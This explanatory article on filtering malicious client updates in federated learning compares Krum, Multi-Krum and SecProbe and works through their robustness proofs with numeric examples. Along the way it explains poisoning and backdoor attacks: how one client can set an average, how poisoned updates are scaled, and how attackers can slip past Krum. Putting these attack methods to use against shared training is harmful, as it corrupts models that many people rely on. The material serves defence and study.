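# Krum and SecProbe: filtering malicious updates in federated learning, with and without a testing dataset

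## How federated learning combines client updates, and why an average is fragile

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, or clients, train the model on their own data and send only the result to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Google now uses it for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard. A European Union data-protection briefing (2025) distinguishes this "cross-device" kind, in which many personal devices each hold a little data, from a "cross-silo" kind, in which a few organisations such as banks or hospitals each hold a lot.

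The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check an update against the examples used to compute it. A broken phone or a hostile participant can send anything, and whatever it sends affects the shared model. Krum and SecProbe are two methods for filtering out such updates. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, compares the updates with one another and, as published, uses no labelled examples on the server. SecProbe, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Deep Learning with Unreliable Participants*, requires such examples because it uses them to score each client's model.

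### One training round

A round begins when the server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current model. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error changes as each parameter changes), adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the error, and repeats. The client then sends its result to the server, which combines the results it receives into a new model for the next round.

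Each client sends the server an update, which may be a gradient, the change in the weights after several steps, or the new weights themselves. The server knows the client's starting weights, so it can subtract them from the new weights to get the change, or add the change to them to get the new weights. Blanchard and colleagues describe clients that send gradients, while in SecProbe they send all their weights.

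The server uses an aggregation rule to combine the clients' updates into one. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client's update by that client's share of the training examples. Suppose one client has 100 examples and its update raises a parameter by 0.2, while a second client has 300 examples and its update lowers the parameter by 0.2. The server then changes the parameter by 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.1.

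Whether averaging neural networks works can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. The average of the two networks was a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives clients the same starting weights by sending them all the same model at the start of each round.

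The same paper lists clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems it does not address. Most federated learning software still doesn't address this problem either. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the aggregation rules and security guarantees of 14 platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and the paper lists no security guarantee for 11 of them. For the other three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, it lists Krum.

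### One client can set the average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that averaging has no defence against even one bad client. They call such a client Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, whether through a fault or malice.

Write each update as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, one per parameter. Suppose *n* clients send V₁, …, Vₙ and the server computes the weighted sum

λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

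with fixed weights, none of them zero. FedAvg has this form, and so does the plain average, where every λ is 1/*n*. Now let client *n* be Byzantine, let it know the other updates, and let U be any vector it would like the server to end up with. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, which cancel, leaving U. For example, suppose three clients have equal weight, the two honest ones send updates of 2 and 4, and the target is −10. The third client sends −36, and the average is (2 + 4 − 36) / 3 = −10.

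Adding honest clients does not protect the average, because the attacker can outweigh them by sending a longer vector. Changing the fixed weights does not help either, unless the attacker's weight is zero. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server would have to identify the attacker before it could assign that weight.

The proof assumes that a malicious client sees the other clients' updates and takes part in the round. Chen and colleagues call the first assumption impractical, since the malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client, compute its reply and still upload in time. Taking part repeatedly is also unlikely. If the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a given client has a 0.001% chance of being picked in five consecutive rounds. Some published attacks need several malicious clients in the same round, which is harder still. With 10 clients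 drawn from 100, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into the round.

In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) agree that an attacker will not normally see the other clients' updates, but they show that it can estimate them late in training, when updates are small and change little from one round to the next. To do this, the attacker subtracts its own last contribution from the global model it has just received. They add that the damage from one such replacement lasts only a few rounds, possibly just one, because the honest clients' updates pull the model back.

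The exact takeover is therefore a worst case, and a brief one if the attacker cannot repeat it. An approximate takeover is nearly as bad. If the third client in the example guesses that the honest sum is 7 when it is really 6, it sends −37 and the average is −10.33 instead of the intended −10. A faulty client can do damage without any knowledge of the other updates. Among 100 equally weighted clients, one that sends 1,000,000 instead of 1 shifts the average by about 10,000. Averaging doesn't limit how much one update can change the result. To limit it, the server has to examine the updates before deciding how much weight to give each one.

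### Careless clients and malicious ones

In a poisoning attack, an attacker sends updates, or trains on data, meant to damage or steer the shared model. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal it because accuracy drops so far. The simplest method is label flipping, where the attacker trains on examples with wrong labels, such as cat images labeled as dogs. NIST cautions that this may require poisoning a large share of the examples.

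A backdoor is harder to detect because it leaves the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a label of its choice. The model learns to predict that label whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. Averaging over many clients would dilute the effect, so attackers multiply the poisoned update by a large factor before sending it, as Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) explain in *FLTrust*. This scaling is a cruder form of the division by λₙ in the proof.

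Label flipping corrupts the training data but leaves the training procedure unchanged. An attacker who controls the client can instead write the update directly, and Cao and colleagues cite work that found this more effective. It is also more general, since the attacker can send any update that bad data can produce.

Many bad updates are unintentional. Zhao and colleagues give the example of several hospitals training a cancer-prediction model together. An experienced physician with advanced equipment tends to record more accurate data than a junior one with poor equipment, and even a good hospital will have periods when its data is less accurate. They call such clients "unreliable participants". SecProbe mainly addresses these clients, although its threat model also includes participants who upload false parameters on purpose.

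*Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes defective and malicious clients with one formula. A client that should send weights w instead sends αw + noise, where α is between −1 and 1. Random noise alone represents a defective device. An α of −1 reverses the sign of every parameter, which is hard to explain as an accident. The difference matters for filtering mainly because a malicious client can study the filter and design its update to pass.

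### When honest clients disagree

A client with nothing wrong with it can also send an odd update if its data differs from other clients' data. Data is IID, or "independent and identically distributed", when every example is an independent draw from one common distribution. If someone shuffled all the training examples and dealt them out to the clients at random, each client's data would be a small fair sample of the whole, and honest updates would differ only by sampling noise. McMahan and colleagues define the IID case as the one in which the expected error on any one client's data equals the error on all clients' data. In the non-IID case, one client's error can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error.

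Real federated data are non-IID almost by definition, since each phone holds what one person types. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish skew in the labels (one clinic sees mostly healthy patients), in the features (another clinic uses a different scanner) and in the quantity of data. They warn that skew makes poisoning worse because attackers can exploit it to manipulate the global model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list clients with a legitimately different distribution among the sources of defective updates, alongside software bugs and attackers. A filter that rejects any update that looks unusual will also reject honest updates from a hospital with unusual patients.

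### What updates give away

Keeping the data with the clients only partly protects it. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple text model whose inputs record which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. For image models, *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that reconstructs training examples from the updates. Two techniques limit this leak at different points.

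Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that Google runs it with thousands of clients per round. It protects against an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. It also interferes with filtering, because Krum needs the distance between each pair of updates and SecProbe needs to run each client's model, and a server can do neither with only the sum. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues described combining security for the server with privacy for the clients as an open problem. Many operators do not have to choose between secure aggregation and filtering, because more than half of the industrial platforms in Chen and colleagues' table do not offer secure aggregation.

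Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result, however much they know already. Take a randomised procedure M, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can thus change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether the record was included. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak worst-case guarantee. The procedure's randomness comes from added noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy.

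People call ε a privacy budget because it accumulates with repeated use. If several procedures run on the same data with independent randomness, their ε's add up, so 100 training rounds at 0.1 each give a total of 10. If the procedures run on separate datasets, the largest single ε covers them all. In federated learning, clients with separate records therefore don't add to each other's totals within a round, but a client's own total grows each time it trains on the same records. Daly and colleagues report ε values between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models. These values assume that the server honestly adds the noise, and they use a slightly relaxed definition that allows an extra probability of 10⁻¹⁰ beyond the bound.

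### The online testing dataset

A server can judge an update by comparing it with the other updates or by testing it on data. Testing requires an online testing dataset, a set of labelled examples on which the server scores client models in every training round (hence "online"). Zhao and colleagues call theirs an "auxiliary validation dataset". Cao and colleagues' FLTrust uses a similar "root dataset" of fewer than 100 examples, but the server trains a reference model on it and compares the clients' updates with that model.

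Such a dataset is separate from the final test set, which researchers use only to report the model's final accuracy. The server uses the online testing dataset in every round to decide which clients' updates to accept, so the model's accuracy on that dataset will overstate its accuracy on other data.

The server normally has no such data because of the tasks federated learning is used for. McMahan and colleagues recommend it when real data from devices is clearly better than the data available in the data centre, but too private or too large to collect. For example, the language of chat messages differs from Wikipedia's, and the photos on people's phones probably differ from those on Flickr. A company with plenty of representative, labelled data could train on it directly. However, scoring takes far fewer examples than training, and Zhao and colleagues consider their auxiliary dataset easy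 to obtain, either from former participants or from a public, hand-labelled collection.

Ma and colleagues doubt that a suitable testing dataset is easy to obtain, because data from clients may compromise privacy and public data may hurt accuracy. They apply this objection to both Krum and SecProbe, which they say "usually need an online testing dataset to adjust the aggregation weight". This is true of SecProbe, where the server runs every uploaded model on the auxiliary data in each round and uses the scores to set each client's chance of being included in the average. But Krum, as Blanchard and colleagues define it, needs no labelled data, because its only inputs are the *n* update vectors and *f*, the assumed upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients.

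## How Krum picks one update by its distance to the others

Krum returns one of the *n* update vectors unchanged, and the server uses it in place of the average. This gives one client a weight of 1 and all the others 0, rather than lowering a suspicious client's weight by degrees. Krum keeps no record from round to round, so a client rejected in one round can be chosen in the next. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

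### Why the update closest to all the others is the wrong choice

An obvious rule is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against a lone attacker. Suppose each update is a single number, five honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and an attacker sends 5.0. The update with the smallest sum is always the one nearest the mean of all the updates. The attacker pulls that mean from 1.12 to 1.77, but 5.0 is still 3.23 away, so the server picks 1.5, which is closest. Sending a bigger number doesn't help, because the mean moves only a sixth as far as the attacker's update.

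Two attackers can beat this rule. If they want the server to adopt 5.0, one sends 5.0 and the other sends 24.4. The seven updates then add up to 35, so their mean is 5.0 and the server picks 5.0. The client that sends 24.4 won't be selected, but it moves the mean. Since it can send any number, the pair can make the server adopt any number they like. Blanchard and colleagues describe the general version, in which up to *f* − 1 attackers send distant vectors and the last one sends the resulting mean.

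The problem with the sum of distances is that it includes remote vectors. One way to exclude them is to examine every group of *n* − *f* updates and keep the most tightly packed. With seven clients and *f* = 2 there are only 21 groups, but with 100 clients and *f* = 20 there are more than 5 × 10²⁰. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, include this rule in their experiments only where the computation is manageable. Krum is a compromise that needs less computation. It scores each update separately, as in the sum-of-distances rule, but counts only the distances to that update's nearest neighbours.

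### The score

For each client *i*, the server computes the squared distance from its update Vᵢ to every other update, keeps the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest, and adds them up:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ.

Krum returns the update with the lowest score. If two clients tie, the one with the smaller identification number wins. If a client sends nothing, the server treats its update as a vector of zeros.

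Now take the five honest clients again, with two attackers who both send 5.0. Here *n* = 7 and *f* = 2, so each update has three neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 |
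| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 5.0 (both) | 5.0, 1.5, 1.2 | 0 + 12.25 + 14.44 = 26.69 |

Krum returns 1.0. The honest mean is 1.12, and the plain average of all seven is 2.23. Submitting the same value helps the attackers, since one of the three distances in each attacker's score is zero. But the other two distances must be to honest updates, which are far away, because each attacker has only one other attacker to match. The trick with 24.4 fails for the same reason. It raises the score of 5.0 to 41.90, and Krum still returns 1.0.

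El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, explain why Krum uses *n* − *f* − 2 neighbours. For any honest client, at least *n* − *f* − 1 of the other clients are also honest. Krum uses one neighbour fewer than that, which leaves *f* + 1 updates outside each neighbourhood. At most *f* of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbour. A malicious update can therefore enter an honest client's neighbourhood only if it is at least as close as some honest update.

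Krum can still pick a malicious update. If the two attackers send 1.45 instead of 5.0, each has a score of 0 + 0.0025 + 0.0625 = 0.065, which is lower than the best honest client's 0.09, so Krum picks 1.45. However, 1.45 lies within the range of the honest updates, and if both attackers send 1.6 instead, their score rises to 0.17 and Krum picks an honest update. Krum limits how far the chosen update can be from the honest ones, whoever sent it.

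### What the guarantee says

Blanchard and colleagues state the limit as a property that they call (α, *f*)-Byzantine resilience. Let *g* be the true gradient, meaning the one a client would get from unlimited data. The honest clients' gradients are independent draws from one distribution G whose mean is *g*. The *f* Byzantine vectors can be anything, and the attackers may choose them after seeing the honest ones. An aggregation rule F is (α, *f*)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if two things hold wherever the Byzantine vectors stand in the list:

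1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0.
2. For *r* = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the form E‖G‖^r₁ × … × E‖G‖^rₙ₋₁, where the exponents add up to *r*.

Condition 1 requires a positive inner product, so the rule's output, averaged over the randomness in the honest clients' data, must point less than 90° away from the true gradient. Training moves the model a small step against the gradient, and a small step against any vector within 90° of it also lowers the error. Plain averaging fails condition 1 because one attacker can set the average to −*g*. Condition 2 prevents the output from occasionally being enormous, which could undo many good steps.

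Krum has this property if *n* is large enough and the honest gradients are accurate enough. Let *d* be the number of parameters, and let σ measure the noise per parameter, so that E‖G − g‖² = dσ². The requirements are 2*f* + 2 < *n* and

η(n, f) × √d × σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 × [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] ).

The angle is then given by sin α = η√d σ / ‖g‖.

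For seven clients and *f* = 2, the fraction inside η is (2 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 1 = 22, so η = √(2 × (5 + 22)) = √54 ≈ 7.35. The typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, √d σ, therefore has to be less than about 14% of the true gradient's length.

This condition is strict, and the seven-client example doesn't meet it. If the true gradient is 1.12, the standard deviation of the noise would have to be below 0.15, but the standard deviation of the five honest numbers is about 0.26. Krum still did well because the condition is sufficient for a good result but not necessary. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that clients meet the condition by computing each gradient on a larger batch, since averaging over *b* examples divides σ by √b. In this example, a batch about three times as large would be enough.

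Larger federations make the condition stricter. With 70 clients and *f* = 20, the same proportion of attackers, η is 39.6 and the noise has to stay below 2.5% of the gradient's length. As *n* grows, η grows like √n if *f* stays fixed, and like *n* if *f* is a fixed share of the clients. Most of this growth comes from the way the proof adds up its bounds, and the filter itself is unlikely to work worse with 50 honest clients than with five.

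### The proof, including rounds that an attacker wins

Blanchard and colleagues compare the winning update with the average of its honest neighbours. The winner has *n* − *f* − 2 neighbours, of which at most *f* are Byzantine, so at least *n* − 2*f* − 2 are honest. The requirement 2*f* + 2 < *n* ensures that there is at least one honest neighbour.

The easy case is when Krum selects an honest client's gradient. The expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2dσ². A gradient's squared distance to the average of several others is at most the average of its squared distances to each of them. So the selected gradient's expected squared distance from the average of its honest neighbours is at most 2dσ².

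The difficult case is a round that a Byzantine vector B wins, because B can be anything and can depend on the honest updates. All that the server's choice reveals about B is that its score is no higher than that of any honest client *i*. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours therefore add up to at most s(i), and it remains to bound s(i):

- Client *i* has at most *n* − *f* − 2 honest neighbours, and each adds 2dσ² in expectation.
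- Client *i* has at most *f* Byzantine neighbours, and each is no further away than some honest update outside the neighbourhood. That outsider could be any of the other *n* − *f* − 1 honest clients, so Blanchard and colleagues replace its squared distance with the sum over all of them, which is (n − f − 1) × 2dσ² in expectation.

Dividing by the number of B's honest neighbours gives

E‖B − average of its honest neighbours‖² ≤ [ (n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) × 2dσ².

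Every distance on the right is between honest updates, so the attackers cannot increase them by sending larger numbers. The inequality also limits the length of B to a constant times the combined lengths of the honest updates, which gives condition 2.

Finally, Blanchard and colleagues add up the bounds for all the clients that might win. For *n* = 7 and *f* = 2, the five honest clients contribute 5 × 2 = 10 and the two Byzantine ones contribute 2 × 22 = 44, so η² is 54. Adding the bounds treats every client as though it won every round, which is the main reason η is so large.

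Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that the average of the winner's honest neighbours is centred on *g*, since each honest gradient has mean *g*. This step is weak because the updates themselves determine which client wins and who its neighbours are, and attackers can influence both. For instance, if attackers always copy the largest honest number, Krum tends to pick a higher update, whose neighbours also tend to be high, so their average is no longer centred on *g*.

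### A shorter proof with a better constant

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that avoids this step and makes no assumption about how the honest updates arise. The bound is for a slight variant of Krum that discards the *f* furthest updates instead of *f* + 1, so each client has *n* − *f* − 1 neighbours besides itself. The variant works for any *f* below *n*/2. With seven clients, it tolerates three attackers, one more than the original.

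Let S be the set of *n* − *f* honest clients, x̄ the mean of their updates, and T the sum of the squared distances from those updates to x̄. The proof has three steps.

1. An honest client's score is at most the sum of its squared distances to the members of S, because the score uses the nearest updates available. Averaged over the honest clients, that sum is exactly 2T. The winner has the lowest score of all, so its score is at most 2T.
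2. The winner's neighbourhood, counting the winner itself, has *n* − *f* members, and so does S. There are only *n* updates in total, so the two sets share at least *n* − 2*f* members.
3. Each shared member is close to the winner (by step 1) and close to x̄ (because it belongs to S). Combining the two distances gives (n − 2f) × ‖winner − x̄‖² ≤ 2 × 2T + 2T = 6T.

The variance of the honest updates is T / (n − f), so the squared error is at most κ times that variance, with

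κ = 6(n − f) / (n − 2f).

Allouah and colleagues call κ the robustness coefficient, and for seven clients and *f* = 2 it is 10. The variance of the five honest numbers is 0.054, so the selected number must be within √(10 × 0.054) ≈ 0.73 of their mean, whatever the two attackers send. The variant returns 1.1, which is much closer to the mean than this bound requires.

This bound also gives a milder noise condition. If the honest gradients are independent draws around *g*, as Blanchard and colleagues assume, the expected output of the variant is within √(6(n − f − 1) / (n − 2f)) × √d σ of *g*. The first square root plays the role of η in condition 1. It is 2.83 instead of 7.35 for seven clients and *f* = 2, and 3.13 instead of 39.6 for 70 clients and *f* = 20. Noise of up to about a third of the gradient's length is therefore acceptable in both cases, and the seven-client example passes. Blanchard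 and colleagues had left open whether the factor must grow in proportion to *n*, and for this variant it does not have to.

### Where training ends up

The good directions from each round must also add up to a good model. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the noise condition holds throughout training, the true gradient shrinks to zero with probability 1. The proof also relies on standard assumptions, such as a smooth error function and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

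But the noise condition cannot hold throughout training, because the true gradient approaches zero near a minimum while the noise from sampling a few examples usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the theorem as showing only that the model reaches a region where the error surface is "almost flat", meaning that ‖g‖ is at most η√d σ. Inside that region, attackers can bias the server's choice because the noise makes their updates harder to distinguish. With the numbers from the seven-client example, the region includes any point where the gradient is shorter than about 1.9, so training would start inside it.

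Farhadkhani and colleagues call the requirement "vanishing variance" and say that real training often violates it. Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ.

With β = 0.99, the current gradient has a weight of only 1% and older gradients make up the rest. Random errors from different rounds largely cancel, so the honest clients' vectors move closer together and a malicious vector must be closer to them to go undetected. However, the running average lags behind the current gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the benefit outweighs this lag for the same variant of Krum and any *f* below *n*/2. Their proof only requires the noise to be bounded. In their image-classification tests, some attacks greatly reduced accuracy with filters that lacked momentum, while filters with β = 0.99 came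 close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

Training can also converge to a flat region where the model is poor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that Krum measures only the overall distance between updates, so in a large model an attacker can change one parameter a lot without standing out. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker who matches the honest clients on every other parameter can shift a single one by 10, a thousand times the normal difference, and still be no more distant than an honest client. Repeated over many rounds, such shifts may steer training towards a poor model even though it converges as the theorem promises.

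El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this attack demanding because the attacker has to collect every honest update before it reaches the server, then solve for the most harmful vector that Krum will still select. They estimate that this takes about *nd* operations divided by the required precision, or 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 clients, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that Krum can be enough against an attacker whose resources are similar to the server's. It is unclear why an attacker would need such high precision, though. At a precision of 1%, the same formula gives 10¹³ operations, which a single modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Seeing all the honest updates in time is probably the bigger obstacle. For stronger protection, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a rule called Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly, then trims outlying values parameter by parameter,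 and requires *n* to be at least 4*f* + 3.

### What Krum costs

The server computes the distance between each pair of updates, about *n*²/2 in all, and each distance takes *d* subtractions and multiplications. It then sorts *n* distances for each of the *n* clients. The running time is therefore O(n²(d + log n)), compared with O(nd) for averaging. With 100 clients and a million parameters, there are 4,950 pairs, so the server adds up about 5 billion squared differences, compared with 100 million additions for the average. The number of parameters, *d*, is usually by far the largest quantity, so it matters most that the time grows only in proportion to *d*. Many older statistical methods for finding outliers need time proportional to *d*² or more, which is impractical for a large neural network.

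The extra work is moderate in a full training system. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues added Byzantine-resilient rules to TensorFlow in *AGGREGATHOR* and measured a 19% overhead for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. They also had to make their code handle infinite and undefined values, since a malicious client may send them.

Krum's larger drawback is that it wastes the work of honest participants. The average of *n* independent gradients has only 1/*n* of the variance of one gradient, and Krum loses that benefit by using a single update. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that when there are no attackers, Krum may need up to *n* times as many rounds as averaging.

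### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum wastes fewer updates by averaging *m* of them instead of returning one. Blanchard and colleagues proposed two ways to choose them. The server can run Krum, remove the selected update, and repeat on the rest until it has selected *m* updates. This multiplies the running time by *m* and requires extra clients. With seven clients and *f* = 2, the server can't make even a second selection, because only six updates remain and Krum needs more than 2*f* + 2 = 6. Alternatively, the server can compute the scores once and average the *m* updates with the lowest scores. Later papers generally use "Multi-Krum" for this one-pass version.

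In the seven-client example, with *m* = 3 the server selects 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.10. With *m* = 5 it averages all five honest updates and gets 1.12. With *m* = 6 it has to include one attacker's update, and the average rises to 1.77. Multi-Krum ranges from Krum at *m* = 1 to the plain average at *m* = *n*.

The best choice of *m* depends on the number of attackers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) tested Multi-Krum with *m* = *n* − *f* in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the NeurIPS conference version of the original Krum paper. A reviewer objected that this setting assumed the server knew the number of attackers, and asked for results with other values of *m*.

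Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but proving it robust took longer. In their first paper, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof, valid for large *n*, for the repeated version of Multi-Krum and left the one-pass version as an open problem. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

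That description is too strong, because Damaskinos and colleagues had already announced a proof for the one-pass version in 2019, for any *m* up to *n* − *f* − 2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that each selected gradient lies, on average, within a cone around the true gradient, and that the average of vectors in a cone also lies in the cone. In 2022 Farhadkhani and colleagues bounded the error of the variant with one more neighbour in terms of the largest distance between any two honest updates. The new result in 2026 was a bound for Multi-Krum in terms of the variance of the honest updates, the measure that Allouah and colleagues had used for Krum. Variance is more informative because a single unusual honest client can greatly increase the largest distance while changing the variance much less.

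### The 2026 bounds

Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest robustness coefficient that works for a given rule. It equals the largest ratio of the squared error to the variance of the honest updates, over all possible updates and all choices of which *n* − *f* clients are honest. They give a range for κ*, not an exact value.

For Krum, they lower the upper bound from 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) to (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f). Since (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83, the improvement is only 3%. Their lower bound comes from an example in which Krum chooses badly. Suppose three clients send 1 and four send 0, with *f* = 2. Krum returns 0, the value of the larger group. But if two of the clients that sent 0 are attackers, who only had to match the smaller group of honest clients, then three honest clients sent 1 and two sent 0. The honest mean is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.36, while the honest variance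 is 0.24. The ratio is 1.5, so κ* must be at least 1.5.

For Multi-Krum with *m* = *n* − *f*, the upper bound is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )².

If that exceeds Krum's upper bound, Krum's bound applies instead. The lower bound is 4*f*/(*n* − 2*f*) when *n* is greater than 3*f*. It also comes from an example, in which two honest clients send −1, three send 0, and two attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers' scores are slightly lower than those of the clients that sent −1, so Multi-Krum averages the three zeros with the two malicious updates and leaves out the two honest updates of −1.

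These formulas give the following ranges for κ*:

| Clients and attackers | Krum | Multi-Krum with m = n − f |
|---|---|---|
| n = 7, f = 2 | 1.50 to 9.71 | 2.67 to 7.13 |
| n = 100, f = 10 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

The ranges overlap in both rows, so they do not show that Multi-Krum has the better worst case. With seven clients, its worst case might even be worse than Krum's. The case for Multi-Krum is stronger when attackers are a small share of a large group and *m* is reasonably large, because its upper bound then falls well below Krum's. When there are very few attackers, the upper bound drops below Krum's only once *m* reaches about 17% of *n*. Even with few attackers and a large *m*, the bound is loose. With no attackers and *m* = *n*, Multi-Krum is the plain average and its error is zero, but the formula gives 1.

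Bareilles and colleagues use the variant with *n* − *f* − 1 neighbours, which can pick a different update from the original rule, although they say the two are equivalent. In the seven-client example, a fourth neighbour raises the score of the update 1.0 from 0.09 to 0.34 and that of 1.1 from 0.11 to 0.27, so the variant returns 1.1 where the original returns 1.0. The difference is harmless here, but because of it the 2026 bounds, like those of Allouah and colleagues, do not strictly apply to Krum as Blanchard and colleagues first published it.

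## What Krum needs in place of a testing dataset

Every step of Krum is arithmetic on the updates. The server never runs a client's model on an example, so it doesn't need labels. Blanchard and colleagues do assume that honest clients draw their training examples independently from one distribution.

Ma and colleagues say that Krum usually needs an online testing dataset, but they contradict this elsewhere in the same paper. Their review of earlier defences says that Krum adds up each client's distances to all the others and chooses the client with the smallest sum. That is actually the simpler rule that two attackers can beat; Krum counts only the distances to the nearest neighbours. In their experiments, SecProbe selects updates by testing accuracy and Krum selects them by distance. They also write that the earlier defences all need an "online detection process", which is true of Krum because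 it runs in every round. They may have confused an online process with an online dataset.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues distinguish detection by model metrics, which requires a validation set that the server may not have, from detection by update statistics. Their description of Krum uses no validation set. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) likewise separates "distance-based" from "validation data-based" methods.

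Ma and colleagues propose an alternative called DeepSA, a neural network that recognises abnormal client models. The server trains it before federated learning starts, using normal model parameters from clients or a public dataset. Ma and colleagues object to these same two sources, although the server needs them only once for DeepSA.

Krum's accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points below SecProbe's on all four datasets in a simulation of 100 clients with IID data. About a quarter of the clients sent corrupted parameters in any round. When these clients reversed their parameters, Krum reached 71% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SecProbe reached 78%. The researchers attribute Krum's lower accuracy to the limited number of participants. Another likely reason is that Krum uses one client's update and discards the other 99.

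In place of testing data, Krum needs a usable value of *f*, a majority of honest clients, honest updates that resemble one another, and access to the distances between updates.

### A bound on the number of attackers

The server has to choose a value, f̂, for the number of attackers before it knows the true number, *f*. If f̂ is lower than *f*, Krum counts too many neighbours when it scores each update, so distant updates affect the scores.

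Suppose six honest clients all send 1 and three attackers send 5, 20 and 20. With f̂ = 3, each update has four neighbours, the honest clients score 0, and Krum returns 1. With f̂ = 0, each update has seven neighbours. An honest client's neighbours then include the 5 and one of the 20s, so its score is 16 + 361 = 377. The client that sent 5 scores 6 × 16 + 225 = 321, so Krum returns 5. The attackers can make Krum return any number they like by moving the two distant values further out.

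Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that a rule designed for f̂ attackers can have unlimited error, and training can diverge, when there are more than f̂ attackers. Their example is the trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

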